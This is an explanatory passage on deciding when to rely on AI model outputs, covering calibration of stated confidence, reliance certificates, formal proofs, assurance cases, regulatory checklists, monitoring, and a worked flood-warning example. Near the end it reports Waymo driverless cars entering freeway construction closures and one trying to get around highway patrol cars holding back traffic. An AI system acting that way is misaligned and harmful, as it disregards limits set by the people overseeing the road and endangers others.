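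A distribution shift breaks even the average guarantee, because a new error no longer has an equal chance of taking each place in the list. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, Eniolade (2026) trained five models to detect chronic kidney disease from the records of a hospital in India. The models' sets of possible diagnoses were meant to contain the right one for 90% of patients. They did so for 80–98% of test patients from the same hospital, but for only 21–25% of 97 patients in Boston. In this deliberately harsh test, the Boston records lacked seven of the 24 inputs, so Eniolade filled them in with typical values from India.

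The outputs of some models showed almost no sign of the failure. One model returned a single definite diagnosis for 99% of the Boston patients and was right about a quarter of them. Another returned an empty set for more than half of the Boston patients, compared with about 3% of the Indian test patients, which was a visible sign of trouble. The method sets its cutoff from past errors, so it can't account for later changes. After a forest fire above the town, the officer would need errors from new storms before she could trust the range again.

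### A language model's stated confidence

A language model usually gives no range, but a user can ask it to rate its confidence in an answer from 0 to 100. Developers can also look up the probability the model assigned to the words it wrote, or ask the same question many times and count how often the answer recurs. The framing of the prompt affects the confidence estimate. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that models are less overconfident about an answer when the prompt presents it as the user's own, which improved calibration by up to 26%.

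The models of 2026 differ widely in calibration. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) scored them on a private set of multiple-choice questions, using the Brier score. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, at 0.103, and tended to be underconfident. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.367. Two models beat the human tester, and newer models weren't always better than older ones.

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked models to read values off images of charts and to state their confidence:

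| Model | Average stated confidence | Answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 89% | 97% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98% | 97% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 84% |

A stated confidence of 98% was about right for GPT-5.6 Sol but far too high for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a user can't interpret the number without a record of that model's accuracy on that kind of task. When Sánchez had the models search a folder that mixed useful documents with irrelevant ones, GPT-5.6 Sol answered only 79% of the questions correctly. Sánchez writes that models in this test stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong, but an audit found that several of the study's conclusions depend on how the grading software marked answers.

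Models can be much worse at predicting whether they will succeed at very hard tasks. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra estimate its chance of settling each open conjecture on a list from geometric analysis, and then had it try. On the 87 conjectures that were clearly stated and still open, its average estimate was 62%, but it solved nine, or 10%. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by estimating 50% every time.

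Part of this overconfidence comes from how the model chose the conjectures. It listed only those it thought it had at least a 50% chance of solving, so it was more likely to include the ones whose chances it overestimated. Its estimates were still useful for ranking, since it solved four of the 17 conjectures it rated at 75% or more and five of the other 70. A mathematician with time for only a few would do well to start with the highest-rated.

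A user can correct inflated confidence scores if she has recorded enough outcomes. If answers rated at 98% are right 84% of the time on her kind of question, she should treat 98% as 84%. But if the model gives nearly every answer 98%, she still can't tell which ones are wrong. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) draws the same distinction for systems that decline to answer when unsure. Calibration alone can't help such a system if it rates its wrong answers higher than its right ones.

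### Uncertainty about the wrong thing

A correct measure of uncertainty can still mislead someone who applies it to a different question. Trivedi and Nord (2025), in *On the Need to Align Intent and Implementation in Uncertainty Quantification*, call this *construct drift*. For example, researchers who predict the properties of molecules often train several networks and report the spread of their outputs as the uncertainty of the prediction. But this spread is not guaranteed to be related to the size of the error, and networks trained on the same faulty data can agree closely on a wrong value.

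Suppose the firm tells the officer that the peak model's average error is zero, give or take 3 centimetres. That may be a valid 90% range for the *average* over 99 nights. But if the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres, the 90% range for a single night is 33 centimetres either way, about ten times as wide. An officer who applied the 3-centimetre range to tonight's forecast could leave people in a street that is about to flood.

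It is easy to make the same mistake with word probabilities. A model might split its probability between "the shelter is at the school" and "go to the school", so each wording gets a low probability even if the model almost always names the school. A sentence may also get a high probability only because people often write it.

Trivedi and Nord recommend that researchers state what they are estimating, what decision the estimate is for, which measure of uncertainty they used and what justifies it. A buyer can ask a vendor for the same four things.

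### The reliance certificate

Conformal prediction needs past errors, and a user needs past outcomes to interpret stated confidence. Many recommendations have neither, because nobody ever learns the right answer. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose judging such a recommendation by the range of situations in which it is supported. They deliberately leave "supported" undefined, along with which variations of a situation count as reasonable. They distinguish four categories:

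- No warrant: the recommendation isn't supported even in the situation the user asked about.
- Conditional warrant: it is supported there, but not in some reasonable narrower version of the situation.
- Basic warrant: it is supported in every reasonable narrower version, but not in some broader or related situation.
- Strong warrant: it is supported in all of these.

Nobody can observe support directly, so they estimate the category with a *reliance certificate*, a record of whether the model changes its recommendation in four tiers of tests:

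| Tier | What the tester changes | Category if the recommendation changes here but in no earlier tier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing, but asks the question ten more times | No warrant |
| 1 | Only the presentation, such as the order of the options | No warrant |
| 2 | The situation, to a narrower one | Conditional |
| 3 | The situation, to a broader or related one | Basic |

A recommendation that passes all four tiers gets strong warrant.

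Suppose the officer asks a language model whether a siren or a text message is better for warning residents of a flood at night, and it recommends the siren. For tier 0, she repeats the question ten times, and it chooses the siren every time. For tier 1, she swaps the order of the two options, replaces "residents" with "inhabitants", and asks which method is *worse*. Its answers still favor the siren. For tier 2, she asks about parents of small children, people in the care home and deaf residents, and it recommends the text message for deaf residents.

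The recommendation therefore has conditional warrant. Tier 3 can't change that, but it may reveal another limit, for instance if the model recommends text messages for farmers who live out of earshot. The officer now knows that she needs to find out which residents are deaf before she relies on the recommendation. She could sound the siren and also text those residents.

Vardi and Sedoc tried the certificate on seven models. They wrote 100 questions, each with two possible answers, on 22 topics from real chatbot conversations, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 generate the variations. GPT-5.6 Sol's recommendations got strong warrant on 36 questions and no warrant on 25. Recommendations from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, got no warrant on 81.

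With no right answers to compare against, they asked 63 people the same questions, expecting more agreement where a recommendation had more warrant. The rank correlation between agreement and warrant was between 0.37 and 0.59 for six of the models. For Llama 3.1 8B it was 0.15, which could be chance. They also used 40 questions whose categories experts had set or checked in advance. The average category rose with the experts' category for all six models tested on these questions, though for one the trend could be chance. GPT-5.6 Sol matched the experts' category exactly on 60% of the questions, more than any other model.

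Agreement among people is a weak standard. The participants split almost evenly on whether an electric car or a train is more energy-efficient per person, and about 64 to 36 on whether coal or solar has the greater environmental impact. The experts' categories are better evidence, but each contained only ten questions.

The certificate picks up something that stated confidence misses. Two models were 100% confident in their answers when asked whether a musician does better to sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat one, but they changed those answers when the testers repeated or reworded the question. For five of the seven models, the certificate helped predict agreement among people even after Vardi and Sedoc accounted for stated confidence. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the gain was too small to rule out chance.

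The pass-or-fail rule is also strict. A certificate takes about 30 queries. If each had an independent 2% chance of producing an odd answer, a recommendation that deserved strong warrant would get it only 55% of the time. The certificate records the number of changes in each tier, so a user can see whether a category resulted from one odd answer or several. The variations that caused the changes are worth reading, as they are often more useful than the category.

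### When consistent models are wrong

A model can give the same bad advice no matter how the request is worded. Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge that a "stubborn" model could have strong warrant for all its outputs. The more often a model is consistent when it is wrong, the weaker its consistency is as evidence that an output is right.

Suppose 70% of a model's recommendations on some subject are good, and 90% of the good ones and 40% of the bad ones pass all the tests. A recommendation that passes then has an 84% chance of being good, and one that fails has a 28% chance. But if 90% of the bad ones also pass, the tests are worthless, because the chance is 70% whatever the result.

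There is some evidence that the models weren't consistently wrong. On 30 of the experts' questions, the experts had also named the better option, and every model recommendation on these questions that had any warrant matched their choice. But the experts had a settled view on these questions, and the models have probably learned from much the same textbooks. The models could still be consistently wrong about something few people have written about, such as this town's river.

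Vardi and Sedoc suggest testing a model on varied recommendations before using it, to see whether it gets a high category for all of them. This test would detect a model that is stubborn about everything, but not one that is stubborn only about flood warnings.

Agreement among several models is weaker evidence that an answer is right when the models share misconceptions. Suppose three models each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and their errors are independent. If all three agree, there is a 98% chance that they are right. Now suppose that on one question in ten, all three have learned the same misconception and give the same wrong answer. Their errors on the other questions are independent, and each model is still right 80% of the time overall. If all three agree, the chance that they are right falls to 86%.

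With ten such models, it drops to 73%. When ten models make separate mistakes, at least one usually gives a different answer, so a unanimous answer is more likely to come from a shared misconception. Models trained on much the same text may well share some misconceptions, so the officer would probably learn more from a neighbouring town that has used both sirens and text messages.

### Outputs that a proof checker can verify

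Some outputs come with evidence that a user can check without trusting the system. A *proof checker* is a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language. Khaitan and colleagues provided proofs in Lean, a formal language, for the nine conjectures that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra solved and for four other problems. The proofs run to about 13,000 lines, and the checker accepted all of them.

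A proof that passes establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement is what people meant. Two of the 13 proofs were correct but didn't solve the intended problem. In one case, the researchers' wording of the conjecture allowed a quantity to be zero, so an equation imposed no real condition. In the other, they had left out a technical condition that was in the original problem. They didn't count either proof as a solution.

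Translating a problem into the formal language can also introduce mistakes. To check for these, Khaitan and colleagues had one model translate each Lean statement back into literal English and another compare the result with the original. In an early draft, this exposed a missing change of scale that could have made one of the theorem's assumptions impossible to satisfy. A theorem with an impossible assumption is true but never applies, like a proof that the street stays dry whenever the river is both above and below 3 metres. The final versions of all 13 passed, including the two that answered the wrong question, presumably because the mistake was in the question, not the translation.

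Some of the proofs also state certain geometric facts as assumptions, because Lean's main library doesn't yet define all the geometry that the conjectures involve. A mathematician who wants to use the results has to read those assumptions, but she doesn't have to check the thousands of lines that follow from them.

Formal proofs can cover software too. For example, a developer might prove that a single-threaded program, one that does only one thing at a time, can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

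Each part of that statement limits what a user can rely on. The proof doesn't cover multithreaded versions, inputs above the set size, or wrong answers from a program that runs smoothly. Within those limits, it holds for every input, while a test covers only the inputs someone tried.

If an agent rewrites the program that collects the town's gauge readings, the officer could ask for a proof that it sends an alert whenever a reading is 2.7 metres or more. She should have someone explain in plain words the formal statement that was proved, and ask what the program does when a reading is missing or arrives in feet. She would still have to inspect the gauge, because the proof would hold even if the gauge had sunk into the mud and its readings were wrong.

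## Combining the evidence and keeping it current

The flood officer now has several kinds of evidence about the peak model, including its past errors, the range of nights they cover and the condition of the gauge. She has to combine them into one of four verdicts:

- Rely: act on the output wherever she planned to use it.
- Rely within limits: act on it only in named conditions, such as nights without snow.
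- Rely with checks: act on it only after an independent source agrees.
- Do not rely: decide as if there were no output.

Each verdict applies to one use of the model. She might rely on the model unchecked to keep the riverside car park open, but not to leave people in the street, because a mistake about the car park does less harm.

### Assurance cases and their doubts

Engineers who build aircraft controls or nuclear shutdown systems set out their reasoning in an *assurance case*. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes the three parts of an assurance case. Claims state properties of the system or its surroundings, evidence comes from observations and tests, and an argument connects the two, building from smaller claims to one main claim.

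The officer's main claim might be that an output below 2.7 metres is a good enough reason to leave the street occupied on a night of heavy rain. It rests on four smaller claims:

- The output stands for the highest hourly level at the town gauge.
- After outputs below 2.7 metres, the river has topped its bank rarely enough to meet her threshold.
- Tonight resembles the nights in the record.
- Nobody has since changed the model, the rain forecast or the gauge in a way that matters.

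Setting the claims out like this exposes gaps. A thousand good nights support the second claim but do nothing for the fourth.

She also records every doubt, which engineers call a *defeater*. Someone may doubt a claim (the river flooded last March after an output of 2.3 metres), a piece of evidence (the gauge may have sunk) or the step from the evidence to the claim (the record dates from before the forest fire). Beside each doubt she writes what would settle it and who will find out. She later marks it as answered, open or accepted. "Accepted" means that she can't remove the doubt but has allowed for it. She should keep answered doubts on file because they may need answering again. For example, a spring survey of the gauge is no longer a good answer after an autumn flood.

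Bloomfield and Rushby think a strong case should be *indefeasible*, which roughly means that no credible new information would overturn it. They also think people should argue against the case. The officer will naturally look for support for her own case, so it would help to ask a colleague from another town to write some of the doubts.

If the main claim follows whenever all four smaller claims are true, she can also put an upper limit on the total doubt. The chance that at least one of them is false is at most the sum of their separate chances of being false, even if the doubts are related. With doubts of 0.5%, 1%, 1% and 2%, the main claim is at least 95.5% likely to be true.

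Engineers need these arguments because testing alone can't support the strictest claims. To show that a critical aircraft system fails less than once in a billion hours, they would have to test it for about 115,000 years. Bloomfield and Rushby note that prior confidence in the design reduces the testing required. If engineers know nothing else about the system, *n* hours without a failure give only about an even chance of another *n* hours without one. If they are already 95% confident that the system has no faults, the same test makes another 10*n* hours without a failure likely.

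Bloomfield and Rushby don't think anyone can get that confidence by examining a trained model, because its inner workings are opaque. They prefer to surround it with simpler systems that engineers can fully understand. Their view gives the officer a reason to use checks and limits.

### Why multiplied scores don't give a probability

At the end of 2025, an aerospace engineer proposed a much quicker way to combine evidence about a language model's answer. The user would rate how well the training data cover the topic, whether the specific question falls within the range of those data, and how stable the answer is when someone varies the question. Multiplying the three ratings would give an overall confidence, defined as the probability that the answer is correct. For a patient who asks whether her symptoms mean Lyme disease, the illustrative ratings give

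0.95 × 0.25 × 0.50 = 12%

The resulting advice, to see a doctor, is sensible. The engineer also says that the ratings are only illustrations and that the three factors aren't really independent. But even if the factors were independent, the product wouldn't be the probability of a correct answer.

If a yes-or-no answer had only a 12% chance of being right, the opposite answer would have an 88% chance, and the patient could get a fairly reliable diagnosis by reversing the model's answer. Poor coverage and unstable answers are reasons to think the model's answer is little better than a guess, which is very different from being wrong 88% of the time.

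Multiplying ratings also lowers the combined score as evidence is added. Three ratings of 95% give 86%, and ten give 60%, so an answer that passed ten good tests would look worse than one that passed three.

If the ratings were the chances that three independent conditions hold, their product would be the chance that all three hold. An answer can still be right when one of them fails:

P(correct) = P(all hold) × P(correct if all hold) + P(not all hold) × P(correct if not all hold)

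Suppose answers are right 95% of the time when all three conditions hold and 60% of the time otherwise. The probability that an answer is right is then 0.12 × 0.95 + 0.88 × 0.60 = 64%. Adding up the doubts, as in the assurance case, gives no guarantee about the answer here, because the doubts of 5%, 75% and 50% total more than 100%.

A better use of the ratings is to group past answers with similar ratings and count how many in each group were right. If 26 of the 40 answers in a group were right, the group's estimated accuracy is 65%, and the true rate is probably between 50% and 78%. Without such records, the user has no basis for a percentage and should check the answer.

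The engineer's follow-up, *A Black-Box Procedure for LLM Confidence in Critical Applications*, replaces the product with two steps. The user first turns off web search and asks a simple question on the topic. If the model can't answer, she doesn't use it for that topic. If it can, she turns search back on, asks her real question several times in separate conversations and checks how much the answers vary.

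The engineer tried this by asking four models 640 questions about eight sports leagues. The main question was how many hours of play a league had in one season. The models' stated confidence did not predict their accuracy, and one model reported 90% confidence in an answer that was off by almost 30%. Stability was a much better predictor, with an R² of 0.995 among topics that passed the first step.

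That figure is partly a result of how accuracy was measured, which was by how close the number was to the truth, averaged over five attempts. If four attempts are right and one is far off, the outlier lowers both the average accuracy and the stability. Stability also doesn't reveal consistent errors, as with the least-known league, where a model repeatedly guessed too many games. The first step screens out some of these cases. The procedure is an easy way to find answers that need checking, but results from one type of sports question aren't enough to establish that it works for medicine or engineering.

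### Three working procedures

Regulators and professional groups have written longer procedures. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has one for AI models whose results drug companies use to support claims about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) sets out seven steps:

1. State the question that the model will help to answer.
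2. Define the context of use, meaning what the model will do and what other evidence will bear on the question.
3. Assess the risk of relying on the model.
4. Plan how to establish that its outputs are credible for this use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Report the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for this use.

The risk in step 3 depends on how much the model influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. In one of FDA's examples, a model alone determines which participants in a drug trial can go home after a dose that sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction. Influence and consequence are both high, so the risk is high. In the other, a model uses photographs to check whether each vial of an injectable drug holds the right volume. A wrong volume is also serious, but the manufacturer separately measures a sample from each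 batch, so FDA rates the model's influence as low and the risk as medium.

The second rating depends on which faults the sample can reveal. A few vials will reveal a fault that affects a whole batch, but if one vial in 1,000 is underfilled, a sample of 20 has only a 2% chance of including one. A company that lowers its risk rating by adding a check should therefore show that the check catches the errors the model is likely to make.

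FDA lists five options for when the evidence falls short at step 7: add other kinds of evidence, test more rigorously or add training data, introduce controls, change the modelling approach, or reject or revise the use. Several of these amount to relying on the AI system within limits or with checks.

The document was still a nonbinding draft in February 2026, according to Davies (2026) in *The FDA*, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reports that several senior officials have left, making the pace of the agency's AI plans uncertain. The agency is due to finish a separate guidance on AI-enabled medical devices over the coming year, according to Taylor (2026) in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

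In 2004, the OECD adopted principles for models that estimate a chemical's properties from its structure. A model should have a defined endpoint (the property it estimates), an unambiguous algorithm, a defined domain, suitable measures of fit and predictive accuracy, and, if possible, an explanation of the mechanism. A neural network can have an unambiguous algorithm even if nobody understands how it works, provided that others can run the same version and get the same result. That requirement is harder to meet with a commercial language model that its developer updates without notice.

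The third procedure is for engineers who store carbon dioxide or hydrogen underground or extract heat from deep rock. Menke, Elsheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning cannot decarbonise the subsurface until it can be audited*, propose an eight-point checklist:

1. Name the quantity to be decided, such as the highest safe injection rate.
2. Describe the uncertainty, with evidence of calibration.
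3. State the physical limits and raise an alarm if an output breaks them.
4. State the domain and detect cases outside it during use.
5. Report stress tests, such as what happens when a sensor fails.
6. Make every output traceable to its data, model version and human approvals.
7. Say who can override the model and what to do when it gives no answer.
8. Document how an output leads to an action.

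There is good reason to ask for calibration. In the FluidFlower study, several groups forecast the results of a laboratory experiment on carbon dioxide storage, giving ranges that should each have had an 80% chance of containing the result. For most quantities, at least two groups gave ranges that didn't overlap, so at least one range had to miss the result.

| | FDA draft | OECD principles | Underground checklist |
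|---|---|---|---|
| Use | The question, the model's role and the other evidence | The property estimated | The decision and the path from output to action |
| Domain | Test data that suit the use and are independent of the training data | A defined domain | A stated domain and detection of unfamiliar cases |
| Evidence | Performance with margins of error, in more detail for riskier uses | Fit, robustness and predictive accuracy | Calibration, stress tests and an audit trail |
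| Left to judgement | How to rate the risk | How to draw the domain's boundary | How much risk to tolerate and which stress tests to run |

None of the three gives a general accuracy threshold, so users still need to set their own. They also don't give a rule for weighing a strong result on one point against a weak one on another. The underground checklist is the most useful model for the flood officer because it covers what to do when the system fails. But it is a proposal, and Menke and colleagues don't test whether engineers who follow it make better decisions.

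### What to log and when to test again

Every verdict depends on conditions that can change, so the officer needs a record that would show when they do. Menke and colleagues list what an operator should log each time new measurements update an underground model, including the raw data, any rejected readings and why they were rejected, the model version, how well the old predictions matched the new data, and the action taken, with reasons for any override. For the river model, the log should include the rain forecast, the model's version and output, the officer's decision, and the river level the gauge later recorded.

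True outcomes can arrive too late to be useful for checking a model. It would take centuries to learn whether stored carbon dioxide stays underground, but the models that predict this also predict pressures that engineers can measure within months. Suppose only six of the next ten pressure readings fall within a model's 90% ranges. If the ranges were sound and the errors independent, a result that bad would occur about 1% of the time. Pressure readings taken close together often share errors, so the result is a reason to investigate but doesn't yet prove that the model is faulty. Good pressure forecasts also don't prove that the gas will stay underground.

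Early outcomes can mislead because they are incomplete. Suppose a clinic uses a model to predict which patients will return within 90 days. After 30 days, it knows who has come back but not who will come back later. The clinic can compare this month's 30-day return rate with the 30-day rates from earlier months. If 7% of the patients rated low-risk have returned by day 30, compared with the usual 4%, the clinic has a warning two months before the full results arrive, provided that the groups are large enough to rule out chance.

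The flood officer gets each outcome the next morning, but dangerous misses are so rare that counting them could take years to reveal a change. She can detect one sooner from the size of the errors. If the errors normally average zero with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres, their average over 16 nights will usually be within 10 centimetres of zero, so a steady drop of 15 centimetres in the outputs would probably show within a month. She should track nights of heavy rain separately.

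FDA recommends planning in advance how often to monitor a model and what will trigger a new test. A good trigger rarely goes off by chance but usually goes off when the system has become much worse. Suppose the town accepts a 2% error rate from an agent that files repair requests, and a clerk reviews 50 requests a month. If four or more errors trigger a new test, the chance of a false alarm is about 2% each month. If the error rate rises to 10%, the chance that the trigger goes off in the first month is 75%.

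Some changes should trigger a test even if the scores look normal:

- a new version of the model or a new source of input data
- a change in the world, such as a forest fire
- a new use or higher stakes, such as a care home opening on the street
- a serious error or a near miss.

### Waymo's cars on freeways and city streets

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, from November 2026, reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June. In that analysis, Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

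On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. A week later, its cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

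The crash record is consistent with the freeway ban. A car that enters a closed road without hitting anything adds nothing to a count of injury crashes. Closures are also rare. If cars met one every 100,000 miles, 270 million miles would include only 2,700 closures, and bad behaviour at a few dozen would barely affect the overall record.

By the 3/*n* rule, even 270 million miles without a fatal crash would support only a claim that the rate of fatal crashes is below about 11 per billion miles. That is close to the rate for human drivers in the US, which Bloomfield and Rushby put at a little over 10 per billion miles.

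California and Waymo were right to act before anyone was hurt. Airlines and their regulators also investigate minor failures, because one can reveal a fault that later causes a disaster. Keeping the city service running was also reasonable, given its record and because mistakes at lower speeds tend to do less harm. But cities have construction closures too, so Waymo should test how its cars handle those.

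A simple guard may not keep a self-driving car out of a closed lane. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, suggest protecting the car with conventional systems that each cover a narrow set of conditions, such as emergency braking for forward collisions on highways below 80 miles per hour. Emergency braking might stop a car from hitting a barrier, but it may not react if the closed lane is empty. Before returning its cars to freeways, Waymo would need to test them on many different closures and count every wrong entry as a failure, even if there is no collision.

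### One decision from claim to verdict

The flood officer can now put her own decision on one page. All the numbers are invented.

The claim is that if heavy rain is forecast for the night and the peak model's output at six in the evening is below 2.7 metres, the river will stay below 3.0 metres until the following midnight.

With the care home on the street, a wrong output loses 99 times as much as a right one gains, so the threshold for trusting an output is a 99% chance that it is right.

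To establish a record, the firm ran the frozen model on 400 nights of heavy rain that it had kept out of training. The output was below 2.7 metres on 360 of those nights.

| Nights with an output below 2.7 metres | Number | River topped the bank | Stayed below |
|---|---|---|---|
| No snow on the ground | 350 | 3 | 99.1% |
| Snow on the ground | 10 | 2 | 80% |

The figure for nights without snow is just above the threshold, but three floods in 350 nights are compatible with a failure rate of up to 2.2%, which would put the figure below the threshold.

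The officer can have a volunteer check the upstream gauge, at a burden of 0.1 units, and clear the street if the gauge passes its warning mark. Over the 400 nights, the gauge passed that mark on 29 of the 30 nights when the town's river topped its bank, and on 10% of the other nights.

The table gives the average value of each choice relative to clearing the street, on a night without snow. The cautious column assumes the model fails on 2.2% of nights and the upstream gauge misses 15% of floods, which are the 95% upper bounds.

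| Choice | Best estimate | Cautious estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Rely without a check | 0.1 | −1.2 |
| Rely with a check | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Clear the street | 0 | 0 |

Doubts:

- The gauge may have sunk. Answered: a surveyor levelled it last month.
- The weather service has changed its rain forecast. Answered: it reran the new version on 100 of the old storms, and the model's outputs moved by at most 4 centimetres.
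- A cloudburst between the two gauges could defeat both the model and the check. Accepted: the upstream gauge caught all three of the model's misses, but three cases are too few to show that the errors are unrelated. If it caught only half of such misses, checking would still be worth about 0.4 units on the best estimate, but it would be worse than clearing the street on the cautious one. She therefore also posts a watcher on the bridge, who will call her if the river reaches 2.5 metres.

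Verdict when the output is below 2.7 metres:

| Tonight's conditions | Verdict | Action |
|---|---|---|
| No snow, and the volunteer can reach the upstream gauge | Rely with checks | Leave the street occupied unless the gauge passes its mark or the watcher calls |
| No snow, but the road to the gauge is closed | Do not rely | Clear the street |
| Snow on the ground | Do not rely | Clear the street |
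| More rain forecast than in any storm on record | Do not rely | Clear the street |

On snowy nights, relying on the system is worth slightly less than clearing the street, even with the check. This assumes a 20% failure rate, and ten nights are too few to rule out a much higher one.

The officer dates the page and sends a copy to the firm, which agrees to tell her before it changes the model. She will reopen the decision after any flood that follows an output below 2.7 metres, and after any change to the model, the rain forecast, either gauge or the valley. Whether or not any of these happens, she will reopen it before next autumn's storms.
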